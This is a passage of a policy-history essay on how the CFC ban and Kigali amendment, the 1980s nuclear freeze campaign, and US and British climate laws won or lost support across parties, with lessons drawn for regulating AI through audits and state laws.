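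Neither bill became law, and the ban took effect on schedule. A few weeks after the hearing, Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The prize may have embarrassed the skeptics, but business interests were probably a bigger obstacle. Companies had spent years preparing for a deadline that was by then three months away, and those that had invested in substitutes would have lost money if CFCs had stayed on the market. President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, could also have vetoed a repeal.

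The skeptics did better where fewer companies opposed them. Arizona passed a law permitting freon, DuPont's brand of CFCs, and Phoenix New Times' *Freon Easy* quotes its Republican governor, Fife Symington, dismissing the fears about ozone as "hokey science". The law couldn't lift the federal ban. In November Rohrabacher turned to computer models of global warming, according to AIP's *Rohrabacher Challenges Implications of Global Warming* (1995). Many of the largest companies affected by climate regulation opposed it too.

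The parties began to divide over ozone, at least among their leaders. The policy survived because this division came after the industry had switched from opposing regulation to supporting it.

### The Kigali Amendment and the rules in 2026

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the countries in the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs. Manufacturers again supported the change. Two industry associations, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sent witnesses to a U.S. House hearing in January 2020. That December, during Trump's first term, Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which reduces the supply of HFCs in stages.

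The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Twenty-one Republicans voted for it, enough to reach the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs, but all 27 votes against it also came from Republicans. Business support was no longer enough for a unanimous vote, perhaps because the amendment was about the climate, which had become a partisan subject by then.

In May 2026 Trump's EPA loosened a Biden-era rule on how companies use HFCs. New supermarket refrigeration systems now have until 2032 to meet the strictest limits. The EPA expects the changes to save $976 million, according to Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act* (2026). The agency left the AIM Act's supply cuts in place and mostly kept the final limits. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to how the agency carries out the act (Kurt, *SCOTUS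 Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*, 2026).

Much of the resistance to the new rule came from business, where companies that have already paid for a transition tend to defend it. *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) describes a backlash among American manufacturers. Three trade groups sued, as did several states and the Natural Resources Defense Council. One of the trade groups, HARDI (2026), which represents distributors of heating and cooling equipment, argued that the rule would raise demand for HFCs while the law was cutting the supply. It cited the EPA's forecast that refrigerant prices would rise by 12% to 24% by 2029. But companies that have yet to pay for a transition tend to want a delay, and food retailers and chip makers had asked for more time. *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026)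 reports that one refrigeration company sued because the EPA had not loosened the rules enough. The lawsuits were still going on in November.

### Whether low cost came before agreement

Low cost explains the agreement better than a cross-party message does. Consumers acted before the parties took positions, and Reagan's advisers won him over with arguments about lives, money and American industry. Cost also accounts for the vote against Kyoto and the failure of the repeal bills. But the vote on Kigali suggests that a cheap remedy doesn't keep a whole party's support, though it may keep enough to pass a treaty. Regulation itself helped to lower the cost, so the politicians who acted in 1977 and 1978, when the science was less certain and the substitutes did not exist, deserve some of the credit.

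The ozone case is a better precedent for AI audits and testing than for a pause in AI development. DuPont could give up one refrigerant and sell another at a higher price, but a company that stops developing advanced AI has no obvious substitute to sell. Audits and incident reports cost far less than a pause, and some companies already accept them. State AI laws could also have the effect that the EPA's powers had in 1987, because a company that expects strict rules in several states has a reason to accept federal rules. Preempting state laws without setting federal safety rules would remove that reason.

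DuPont's history also bears on David Sacks's charge that Anthropic supports regulation to hurt its competitors. DuPont expected to profit from the Montreal Protocol at the expense of smaller producers that could not make the substitutes. The treaty still worked, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover within decades. In 1990 Congress dealt with part of the problem of companies profiting from the regulation by taxing the extra profits they made on CFCs as the supply shrank.

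## The nuclear freeze campaign, 1980 to 1987

The nuclear freeze campaign had a mass movement behind it, but no industry ally comparable to DuPont, which supported the Montreal Protocol on ozone by the time governments signed it. From 1982, most Democrats in Congress backed the campaign's demand, while President Reagan opposed it. Reagan later moved toward arms control, and in December 1987, three months after the Protocol was signed, he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Scholars still disagree about how much credit the movement deserves.

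### A demand simple enough for a ballot

At the end of the 1970s, American peace groups were asking their own government to stop building nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised them to ask both superpowers to stop together. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that most Americans would then agree with them. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and new aircraft meant mainly to carry them. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* quotes her as explaining that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

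Making the freeze mutual helped to answer the objection that the Soviet Union would race ahead. Trump and Vance raise the same objection about China when someone proposes slowing AI down. A mutual freeze did not solve the problem of cheating. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) thought each country could monitor the other's deployments and full missile tests from a distance, but production would be difficult to check.

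The proposal attracted little notice until November 1980, when voters in three state senate districts in Massachusetts endorsed it. On June 12, 1982, perhaps a million people marched in New York to demand disarmament. That autumn, over eleven million Americans voted for the freeze. Roach and Tullos (1983), in *The Freeze Down South*, report that it won in nine of ten states and in all but three of 37 local referendums. (Lowenthal and Freedman give a lower count for November alone, 25 wins out of 28.)

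Polls also showed wide support for arms control. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* cites a Gallup poll from early 1982 in which more than three-quarters of Americans wanted both countries to halve their arsenals. That figure doesn't show how Republicans answered, but the referendums offer some evidence. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) lists eight states that voted yes in November. Seven of them had chosen Reagan two years earlier, so many of his voters probably supported the freeze too.

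The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that many people had used the ballot to express a general hope for less nuclear danger. It added that Americans had consistently told pollsters they opposed any agreement that left their country weaker than the Soviet Union. Both points seem fair. A voter could support a freeze because she assumed the two arsenals were about equal, and change her mind if Reagan persuaded her they were not.

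### A two-vote defeat in 1982

In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, introduced a nuclear freeze resolution. The Federation of American Scientists listed endorsers of the resolution who had experience in arms control, including William Colby, a former director of the CIA, and the physicist Hans Bethe.

Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington, and John Warner, a Republican from Virginia, responded with a resolution that proposed a freeze only after both countries had cut their forces to "equal and sharply reduced levels". Jackson argued that freezing first would leave Western Europe "naked", because the Soviet Union already had new medium-range missiles in place and the United States did not. This version had 61 Senate sponsors, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, and Reagan endorsed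 it. Lowenthal and Freedman observed that the dispute was now less about whether to freeze than about whether to freeze or reduce first. A senator could therefore tell voters he supported a freeze and still vote for every weapon Reagan wanted to build before the freeze took effect.

In June, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a resolution close to Kennedy and Hatfield's. Seven Republicans voted for it, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. On August 5, the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace it with a version that Reagan supported. The White House had paid little attention until the last few days before the vote, when it called or wrote to nearly every undecided member, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*.

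The newspaper expected the clearest electoral test to be in New York, where Peter Peyser, a Democrat endorsed by local freeze groups, was running against Benjamin Gilman, a Republican who had sided with Reagan. But Gilman had also written an amendment to Reagan's version, which called the consequences of a continued arms race unacceptable (Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982) summarizes it). Gilman won in November. A mild resolution had let him address nuclear war without supporting the freeze. Democrats gained 26 House seats that year, though, and the freeze's sponsors tried again.

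### What the House passed in 1983

This time the committee approved the resolution 27 to 9, with four Republicans and all but one of the Democrats in favor, according to Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended*. Republicans then fought it on the floor with amendments. In April, the House voted 214 to 194 to shorten the debate, which disposed of about 40 amendments, according to the Oregon Daily Emerald's *Nuclear freeze nears a final vote in House* (1983). The debate still took 42 hours over seven weeks. On May 4, the House passed the resolution 278 to 149, with 60 Republicans in favor.

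By then its meaning had changed a good deal:

| Text | What it asked for | What it left open or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Forsberg's *Call*, 1980 | A mutual freeze on testing, production and deployment | Aircraft that were not mainly for nuclear weapons |
| Kennedy–Hatfield, March 1982 | Talks to "decide when and how" to achieve such a freeze, followed by reductions | The starting date |
| House committee version, June 1982 | The same, as part of Reagan's arms talks, and approval of an unratified 1979 treaty, SALT II | The starting date |
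| Version the House passed, May 1983 | An "immediate" freeze, but also talks on when and how to achieve it | Submarines, one-for-one replacement of weapons, and an end to the freeze if reductions did not follow |

The movement's allies were the first to weaken its demand. The Kennedy–Hatfield resolution asked negotiators only to make it an immediate objective to decide when a freeze should begin, though newspapers and opponents described it as a call for an immediate freeze. The weaker wording probably made it easier for cautious members of Congress to sign.

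Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) lists many more exceptions in its summary of the final text, though some of them did not weaken Forsberg's proposal. One clause allowed the United States to keep modernizing its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement, which was consistent with the mutual freeze she had asked for. But another exception allowed both sides to replace old weapons with new ones of the same type. That would have let production continue, and production was one of the three things she wanted to stop.

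The most damaging change came from a Democrat, Elliott Levitas of Georgia. His amendment, which passed by 221 votes to 203, required reductions to follow the freeze within a reasonable period set by the negotiators. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that both sides understood this to mean the freeze would otherwise end. Robert Michel, the House Republican leader, announced that "the pure 'freeze' has lost", in a speech quoted in Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*. In a statement the next day, Reagan welcomed Levitas's amendment but called the rest of the resolution inconsistent and still refused to support it (Reagan Library, 1983).

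Diluting the House's text therefore won votes there but did not win over the president or the Senate. In October, senators voted 58 to 40 to set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* (1983). The House's text would not have been binding even if both chambers had passed it.

### Voting for the freeze and for the MX missile

On May 24, less than three weeks after it passed the freeze, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123* (1983)). The House has 435 members, so at least 82 must have voted for both the freeze and the MX money. Activists had seen the MX as the kind of weapon a freeze would prevent.

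The vote was more surprising because the previous House, which had more Republicans, had removed all $988 million for the MX missile in December 1982 (Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 751* (1982)). Fifty Republicans broke with Reagan on that earlier vote, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public*. Between the two votes, a commission led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft proposed a compromise in which Congress would pay for the MX, and Reagan would develop a smaller, single-warhead missile and make a more flexible offer to the Soviets. Les Aspin, a Wisconsin Democrat, helped persuade members of his party to support the deal.

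Members who supported both the freeze and the MX could argue that a mutual freeze would not stop the missile until the Soviets agreed to it, and that the missile might give the Soviets a reason to agree. They also got concessions from Reagan for their votes. Eighteen Republican senators wrote to him that their support for testing the MX was only a first step and that they expected him to change his negotiating position, according to press clippings in the Reagan Library (2024). Another paper from the Reagan Library (2024) credits him with significant changes to his original proposal. Members who could refuse to fund a missile had more influence over Reagan than a symbolic resolution did, although they might not have asked for arms control concessions if the freeze had been less popular.

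The MX lost support after that. Attempts to cut its funding failed by 13 votes in July (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 248* (1983)) and by nine in November (Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > House > Vote 409* (1983)). In 1985, Congress limited deployment to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted.

Some politicians endorsed the freeze but did little else for the movement. Alan Cranston, a California Democrat, ran for president as a supporter of the freeze but kept voting for the B-1 nuclear bomber. In *Senator Alan Cranston* (1983), the activist newspaper It's About Times suspected that he supported the freeze only in words. He replied that deterrence required some new weapons for the time being.

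### The charge of foreign manipulation

Opponents made serious arguments about the military balance and verification, and not all of them were Republicans. In a leaflet kept by the Reagan Library, a citizens' committee in Wisconsin pointed out that the leaders of the AFL-CIO opposed the freeze. But the White House also attacked the movement's origins.

On September 24, 1982, William Stearman of the National Security Council sent Reagan's national security adviser an advance copy of a *Reader's Digest* article, Barron's *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'* (*Readers' Digest Article on Soviet Role in Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Stearman, 1982). The article claimed that the Soviet intelligence service was using the freeze to secure military superiority. Ten days later, Reagan said that the people inspiring the movement wanted to weaken America and were manipulating sincere citizens, a remark broadcast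 in the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*. In November he went further, saying he had "no question" that foreign agents had helped to instigate and sustain the movement, and he mentioned the New York march.

The FBI partly supported Reagan. Its spokesman told Human Events, in *The KGB and the Nuclear Freeze*, that the president had relied on solid information from the bureau and that the KGB had tried to influence the peace movement. In January 1983, Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council advised that Reagan say no more on the subject, but he argued in his memo, *Presidential Press Conference* (deGraffenreid, 1983), that congressional testimony supported the president's "careful and limited statement" that there was Soviet influence.

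Reagan's statement had been fairly broad. Soviet officers did try to influence American activists, but that does not show that they created the movement. Edward Boland, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, concluded from the same hearings that there was no evidence the Soviets directed or manipulated it. An FBI report the following March also found no Soviet control.

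Reagan's charge resembles Trump's claim that supporters of an AI slowdown were conspiring to help China. The freeze still won most of its referendums four weeks after Reagan first made the charge. By then, millions of people knew a neighbor, priest or doctor who supported the freeze. Fewer people have such a personal connection to AI safety groups, so a similar charge might do those groups more harm.

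### Reagan adopts the goal

Reagan also tried to claim the movement's cause as his own. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters that he was with them. In May he proposed cutting both countries' ballistic missile warheads by at least a third. This let him argue that the freeze was too modest, because it would hold arsenals at their current level while he wanted to reduce them.

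In March 1983, a week after the House began debating the freeze, Reagan announced a research program on defenses against nuclear missiles and said he hoped to make such weapons obsolete. He was offering a way to escape the threat of nuclear war through American technology instead of the agreement with the Soviets that Forsberg's supporters wanted. The House's final resolution said that a freeze should not prevent measures on strategic systems "to protect U.S. lives", which seems to have left room for the program.

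Reagan softened his tone toward the Soviet Union in January 1984, the year he ran for reelection. In a televised speech, he stressed the two countries' shared interest in peace and said he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. In November he beat Walter Mondale, a Democrat who supported the freeze, in 49 states. The economy was growing strongly, so the result doesn't show that voters had turned against the freeze, but it ended the campaign's hope of getting a freeze by electing a president who supported it.

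The movement was already shrinking as the press lost interest. An interview in the archive of WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, describes local groups trying to understand why the freeze had "worked as a movement" without ending the arms race. The movement's allies in Congress turned to the narrower goal of banning nuclear tests. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* (1985), two Democrats and a Republican introduced a resolution calling for talks on a test ban, and the House adopted it the next year. In 1987, the freeze campaign merged with an older peace group.

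That December, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including those the United States had begun placing in Europe in late 1983. The freeze would have stopped that deployment but left the Soviet missiles in place. Supporters of Reagan's approach can therefore argue that the treaty was better than the freeze, and that refusing the freeze made the treaty possible.

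### Who deserves the credit

The political scientist David Meyer, in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), argues that entering party politics tamed the movement. He bases this on the campaign's history, tracing its demand from local meetings into Congress and electoral politics. In his account, the movement grew partly because Reagan had shut moderate arms control experts out of government, so they looked for allies outside it. Once Congress and the administration began to listen to these experts again, many lost interest in a mass movement. The Levitas amendment and the MX compromise fit this account well.

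The historian Wittner thinks the movement pushed Reagan toward arms control. He draws on government records and former officials' later accounts of how seriously they took the protests. The timing partly supports him, since Reagan's reassuring statements of April 1982 and his proposal of May came soon after the freeze reached Congress. According to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*, too, the White House first needed to respond to the American movement that spring. But in November 1981, when officials worried more about protests in Europe, Reagan had already promised talks on reducing long-range weapons.

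In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf reaches a conclusion similar to Wittner's. He compares several periods of American protest and finds that activism could make governments more willing to negotiate by creating electoral pressure and strengthening sympathetic members of Congress. The comparison helps because the freeze is only one case, and many other things were happening at the same time.

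Other scholars give Reagan's own beliefs more weight. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) uses his early statements and declassified records to argue that he had long wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons. That would explain why he went much further than his advisers wanted, but not why his tone changed when it did. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates the change to late 1983 and stresses Soviet alarm over a NATO exercise that November and Reagan's shock at a military briefing and a television film about nuclear war.

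Those who credit Gorbachev point to his concessions. He took power in March 1985, and in February 1987 he agreed to a treaty on medium-range missiles without first getting limits on American missile defense. He also accepted far more intrusive inspections than earlier Soviet leaders had. By then the freeze movement was weak, so it is a poor explanation for the treaty's timing.

These accounts explain different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. The movement probably hastened Reagan's first offers and helped to limit the MX, but Gorbachev's concessions explain the 1987 treaty much better than the movement does. Meyer is right that Congress weakened the demand for a freeze, but the demand may have had more influence in Congress than it would have had outside it. The White House started telephoning only in August 1982, after two years of local votes and a huge march, when members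 of the House were about to vote.

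## Climate change in the United States and Britain

Leaders of both American parties promised action on climate change in 1988, but the Republicans later turned against it. The shift on nuclear weapons had gone the other way, with a Republican president moving toward a cause that Democrats had taken up first. American climate policy can also show whether a measure survives when only one party has voted for it, which the nuclear freeze couldn't because it never became law.

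### From Bush's promise to Inglis's defeat

In August 1988, while running for president, George H. W. Bush told a crowd in Michigan that people who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect were forgetting "the White House effect". He promised to hold an international conference on the environment in his first year in office. It met a few months late, in April 1990, and dealt with research instead of limits on emissions. In 1992 Bush signed the United Nations climate convention, but only after his negotiators had kept binding targets out of it.

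The parties also agreed on which climate treaties to reject. In July 1997, five months before governments finished the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It opposed any treaty that set new limits for rich countries and none for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Some Democrats who voted for it wanted a treaty and hoped to push China into accepting limits too, while others were protecting coal mines. Senators with opposite aims also voted the same way in the 99–1 vote on state AI laws.

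For another decade, some prominent Republicans wanted limits on emissions. George W. Bush promised in 2000 to restrict carbon dioxide from power plants, then dropped the promise within two months of taking office. In October 2003, Senators John McCain, an Arizona Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, won 43 votes for a bill that would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits. Six Republicans voted for the bill, and ten Democrats voted against it. A second attempt in 2005 won only 38 votes. But McCain ran for president in 2008 on a similar plan, so both parties' nominees that year favored a cap.

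In April 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker at the time, in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change. A group founded by Al Gore paid for it. By late 2011 Gingrich was seeking the Republican presidential nomination and calling the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in years. The advertisement resembled the joint proposals that did well in the Covid experiments, but those experiments could not test what happens when one of the sponsors backs out.

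In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. Its sponsors were Henry Waxman of California and Ed Markey of Massachusetts. Eight Republicans voted yes and 44 Democrats voted no, many of them from areas that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry. The Senate never voted on the bill.

Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, voted against that bill but proposed a carbon tax with a matching cut in payroll taxes. In June 2010 he lost a primary runoff by 71% to 29%. Inglis has blamed the loss mainly on his views on climate change. But he had also opposed sending more troops to Iraq and voted for the 2008 bank bailout, and Tea Party activists were defeating other Republicans that year over the bailout, so his loss is weak evidence of what Republican voters thought about limiting carbon emissions. Still, any Republican thinking of making a similar proposal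 would have had to consider his defeat.

### How the gap between the parties grew

Before the debate over Kyoto in 1997, Republican and Democratic voters held similar beliefs about climate change. By 2000, 14 points separated the shares who told Gallup they worried about it a great deal, and by 2017 the gap was 49 points. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* brings the series up to March 2026:

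| Attitude | Period | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause of warming | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| Same question | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Worry a great deal about climate change | Average, 2009–2016 | 49% | 15% | 34 |
| Same question | Average since 2017 | 69% | 11% | 58 |

Opinion shifted in both parties. Between 2001 and 2026, belief in a human cause fell by 24 percentage points among Republicans and rose by 18 among Democrats. The gap in worry has recently widened mostly because the Democratic average rose by 20 points, while the Republican average fell by four. The average among independents also rose, from 29% to 45%.

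The country as a whole did not lose interest in climate change when the issue became partisan. In March 2026, Gallup found that 44% of adults worried a great deal about it, close to the record and well above the 25% of 2011. Among Republicans the figure was 6%, the lowest Gallup has measured. Climate advocates ended up with more supporters than before but almost none among Republicans. That is a serious handicap under the Senate's 60-vote rule, and it lets a Republican in a safe seat vote against climate measures with little risk.

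A similar gap exists on policy. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 adults in March for *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans in the survey wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, and that this gap has not fallen below 51 points in the ten years Pew has asked the question. National polls in 2026 found much smaller partisan gaps on rules for AI.

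### Gore, industry money and Republican leaders

Many people blame the split on Al Gore, who had been Bill Clinton's vice president and lost the 2000 presidential election to George W. Bush. His film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*, an article in The Conversation by the political scientists Dominik Stecula and Eric Merkley, reports that Gore appeared in 48% of Fox News stories on climate change in 2006 and 57% in 2007. Jim Inhofe, a Republican senator and leading climate skeptic, appeared in none in 2006 and 1% in 2007. Newspapers and the broadcast networks mentioned Gore less, in 13% to 23% of their stories. Fox viewers who disliked Gore would therefore often have heard about climate change in connection with him.

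The polls only partly fit this explanation. The Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) notes that Gallup and Pew both found the parties moving further apart in the two years after the film. But the gap had opened before 2006, and those two years also included a change of control in Congress and a presidential campaign. An article in New Scientist calls Gore a lightning rod for the divide but says it would go too far to claim he caused it. That seems right about the film, though Gore was also the most prominent American supporter of Kyoto in 1997, when the gap began to appear.

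Others blame companies that funded efforts to cast doubt on the science. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a few scientists, conservative think tanks and industry groups disputed the evidence on global warming, much as some of them had disputed the evidence on the harms of tobacco. They also blame journalists who gave both sides equal space.

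Merkley and Stecula tested whether these messages reached the public. For a 2018 study, *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?*, they analyzed decades of climate coverage in large newspapers and on television, including Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*. *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, their summary of this and later work for the Breakthrough Institute, says that people and groups who denied climate change appeared in no more than a quarter of the articles between 1984 and 2014. Only 16% of the industry groups' messages in the coverage denied the science, mostly around the time of the Kyoto Protocol. The share of coverage that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% in 1997 to about 10% in 2014, while the gap between the parties grew.

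This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary news reports led Republicans to doubt the science. It is weaker evidence about industry money, which can have an effect without appearing in a newspaper. Merkley and Stecula did not sample talk radio, and they acknowledge that the campaign may have influenced Republican officeholders. There are signs that it did. From 2008, Americans for Prosperity, a group backed by the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch, asked candidates to pledge to oppose any climate law that raised government revenue, and hundreds of Republicans signed.

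Merkley and Stecula argue that Republican voters were reacting against Democrats. At times Democratic politicians appeared in more than half of climate stories, and at least 90% of their messages supported the science or action on emissions. Republicans appeared less and less after 2001, eventually in under 10% of stories, and their messages were mixed. Fewer than 20% of those messages cast doubt on the science during George W. Bush's presidency. The share rejecting either the science or the policies didn't exceed 40% until Barack Obama's second term. Voters had been dividing for more than a decade by then, so open denial by Republican leaders can't have started the division.

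Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986, and compared it with a computer count of who was speaking in the news. Republican skepticism tended to rise after Democrats became more prominent in the coverage. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science became more skeptical of it.

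The polls alone don't settle the matter, because Democrats talked most about the climate when a bill had a chance of passing, and its opponents were advertising at the same time. From 2008, a recession also gave people other things to worry about. The experiment avoids this problem, but its participants were paid volunteers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, and their answers don't show how long the effect lasted. The result also seems to conflict with the climate research by Ehret and colleagues, in which people responded more to their own side than to the other. Both findings could be true if voters respond to the other party mainly when their own leaders are silent or vague, as Republican leaders were for much of this period.

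Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested whether conservatives doubted global warming because of politicians or because they distrusted science generally. He compared climate change with evolution, which many conservatives also reject but politicians seldom discuss. Conservatives who followed the news were more skeptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it, as Zaller's model predicts.

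Tesler also ran a national survey experiment. It suggested that Americans would be less skeptical of man-made warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a similar consensus on evolution would change little. So Republican leaders probably could have limited the damage by speaking up, whatever Gore did.

Leaders do not always change what people believe about climate change. Quartz's *Trump has been astonishingly successful at getting Republicans to believe* cites Monmouth University polls in which the share of Republicans who believed in climate change rose from 49% in 2015 to 64% in 2017, although Trump dismissed it throughout. But Zawadzki found signs that electing a leader who doubts climate change can alter the public's beliefs. The record low of 6% in Gallup's 2026 poll came in Trump's second term, but the poll measured worry, a stricter test than belief.

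These explanations conflict less than their defenders tend to suggest. Industry money probably influenced mainly Republican politicians, and fewer of them came to support climate action. That left Gore and other Democrats, whom Republican voters already disliked, as its main advocates. If so, concern about AI has an advantage that concern about climate change lacked in 2007, because Bannon and Hawley are still telling conservatives to worry.

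### What became of one party's climate laws

Democrats finally passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022 without any Republican votes. It offered tax credits and grants, which official forecasters valued at about $370 billion, for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make them. Its sponsors used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie.

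Under this procedure, the law could pay companies to cut emissions, but ordering them to do so would have broken the Senate's rules for budget bills. Requirements to test AI models or hire auditors would face the same obstacle.

Republicans then used reconciliation to dismantle much of the law. On July 1, 2025, hours after removing the AI moratorium from the party's budget bill, the Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Trump signed it on July 4.

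| What the 2022 law supported | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Buying an electric car | Ended the credit on September 30, 2025 |
| Home solar panels and insulation | Ended the credits at the end of 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Cut off projects that neither started construction by July 4, 2026 nor enter service by the end of 2027 |
| Nuclear power, geothermal power and large batteries | Kept the credits into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese suppliers |
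| Capturing carbon dioxide | Kept the credit and raised it for some uses |
| Low-carbon fuels | Extended the credit by two years, to the end of 2029 |

Democrats had hoped that the money would protect the law, because most of the new factories were being built in Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to preserve the energy credits, but nearly all of them later voted for the bill that cut the credits. Local investment can't be the whole reason some credits survived, since wind and solar companies, whose credits were cut, had also invested heavily in Republican states. Most of the surviving credits had Republican support for other reasons. Republicans had supported nuclear power for decades, oil companies wanted the money for carbon capture, and farm states grow crops that are sold to fuel makers.

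The party's older climate policy rested on a decision by officials, which proved easier to undo. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Two years later, Obama's EPA issued the endangerment finding, a formal declaration that these gases threaten public health and welfare. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* notes that the finding supported vehicle emission standards under three successive administrations, including Trump's first. Courts had rejected every challenge to it, according to AP's *Public health, green groups sue EPA over repeal of rule* (2026).

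On February 12, 2026, Trump's EPA repealed the finding, along with all federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. The agency made a mainly legal case, arguing that Congress had never authorized vehicle standards meant to address global climate change and citing recent Supreme Court rulings that narrow what agencies may do without clear instructions from Congress. Lee Zeldin, who runs the EPA, also blamed the finding for "trillions of dollars in regulations". Seventeen health and environmental groups sued within a week, and a coalition including 24 states sued in March. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that on October 5 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the repeal while a separate group of young plaintiffs challenges it.

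The limits are therefore gone for now. If the Supreme Court agrees that the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no such power, a future Democratic president could not restore them without a new law.

The 2020 law on HFC refrigerants passed with votes from both parties, and its main limits have so far remained in place under the same EPA. This suggests that cross-party laws are more durable, but bipartisan support may not be what protected this one, since it was also cheap and had industry support.

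Democrats may still have been right to act alone, despite the repeal. No Republican senator was offering to vote for a smaller version in 2022, so the alternative was probably no law at all. For three years the credits helped pay for cars, solar panels and factories, which remained after the credits ended. A law on AI testing might leave less behind, because companies could cancel their audits as soon as Congress repealed the requirement, although the auditors and their methods would still exist.

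### Britain's consensus and its break

Britain passed its main climate law with support from all the large parties. A Labour government proposed the Climate Change Act, David Cameron's Conservatives had pressed for it, and in October 2008 the House of Commons approved it by 463 votes to 3. The act required Britain to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. Governments must set an emissions limit for each five-year period well in advance, on the advice of an independent Climate Change Committee, and publish plans for staying within it. Judges can enforce these duties, and the High Court has twice ruled that a government's plan was inadequate.

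Unlike the American laws, the British law outlasted a change of government. The Conservatives held office from 2010 to 2024, and in 2019 Theresa May's government strengthened the target to net zero, under which the country should emit no more greenhouse gas than it removes from the air by 2050. Tesler compared countries and found that the United States was the only one where political interest significantly predicted both conservatives' skepticism about climate change and liberals' belief in it.

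Heylings, a Liberal Democrat member of Parliament, writes in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that emissions have fallen by almost 42% since the act passed. Coal produced about a third of Britain's electricity in 2008, and the last coal power station closed in September 2024. The act was only partly responsible, because Britain also taxed carbon and followed European pollution rules, and some of its heavy industry closed or moved abroad. But the act gave every government a reason to keep cutting emissions, and gave investors some assurance that policy would not reverse after each election.

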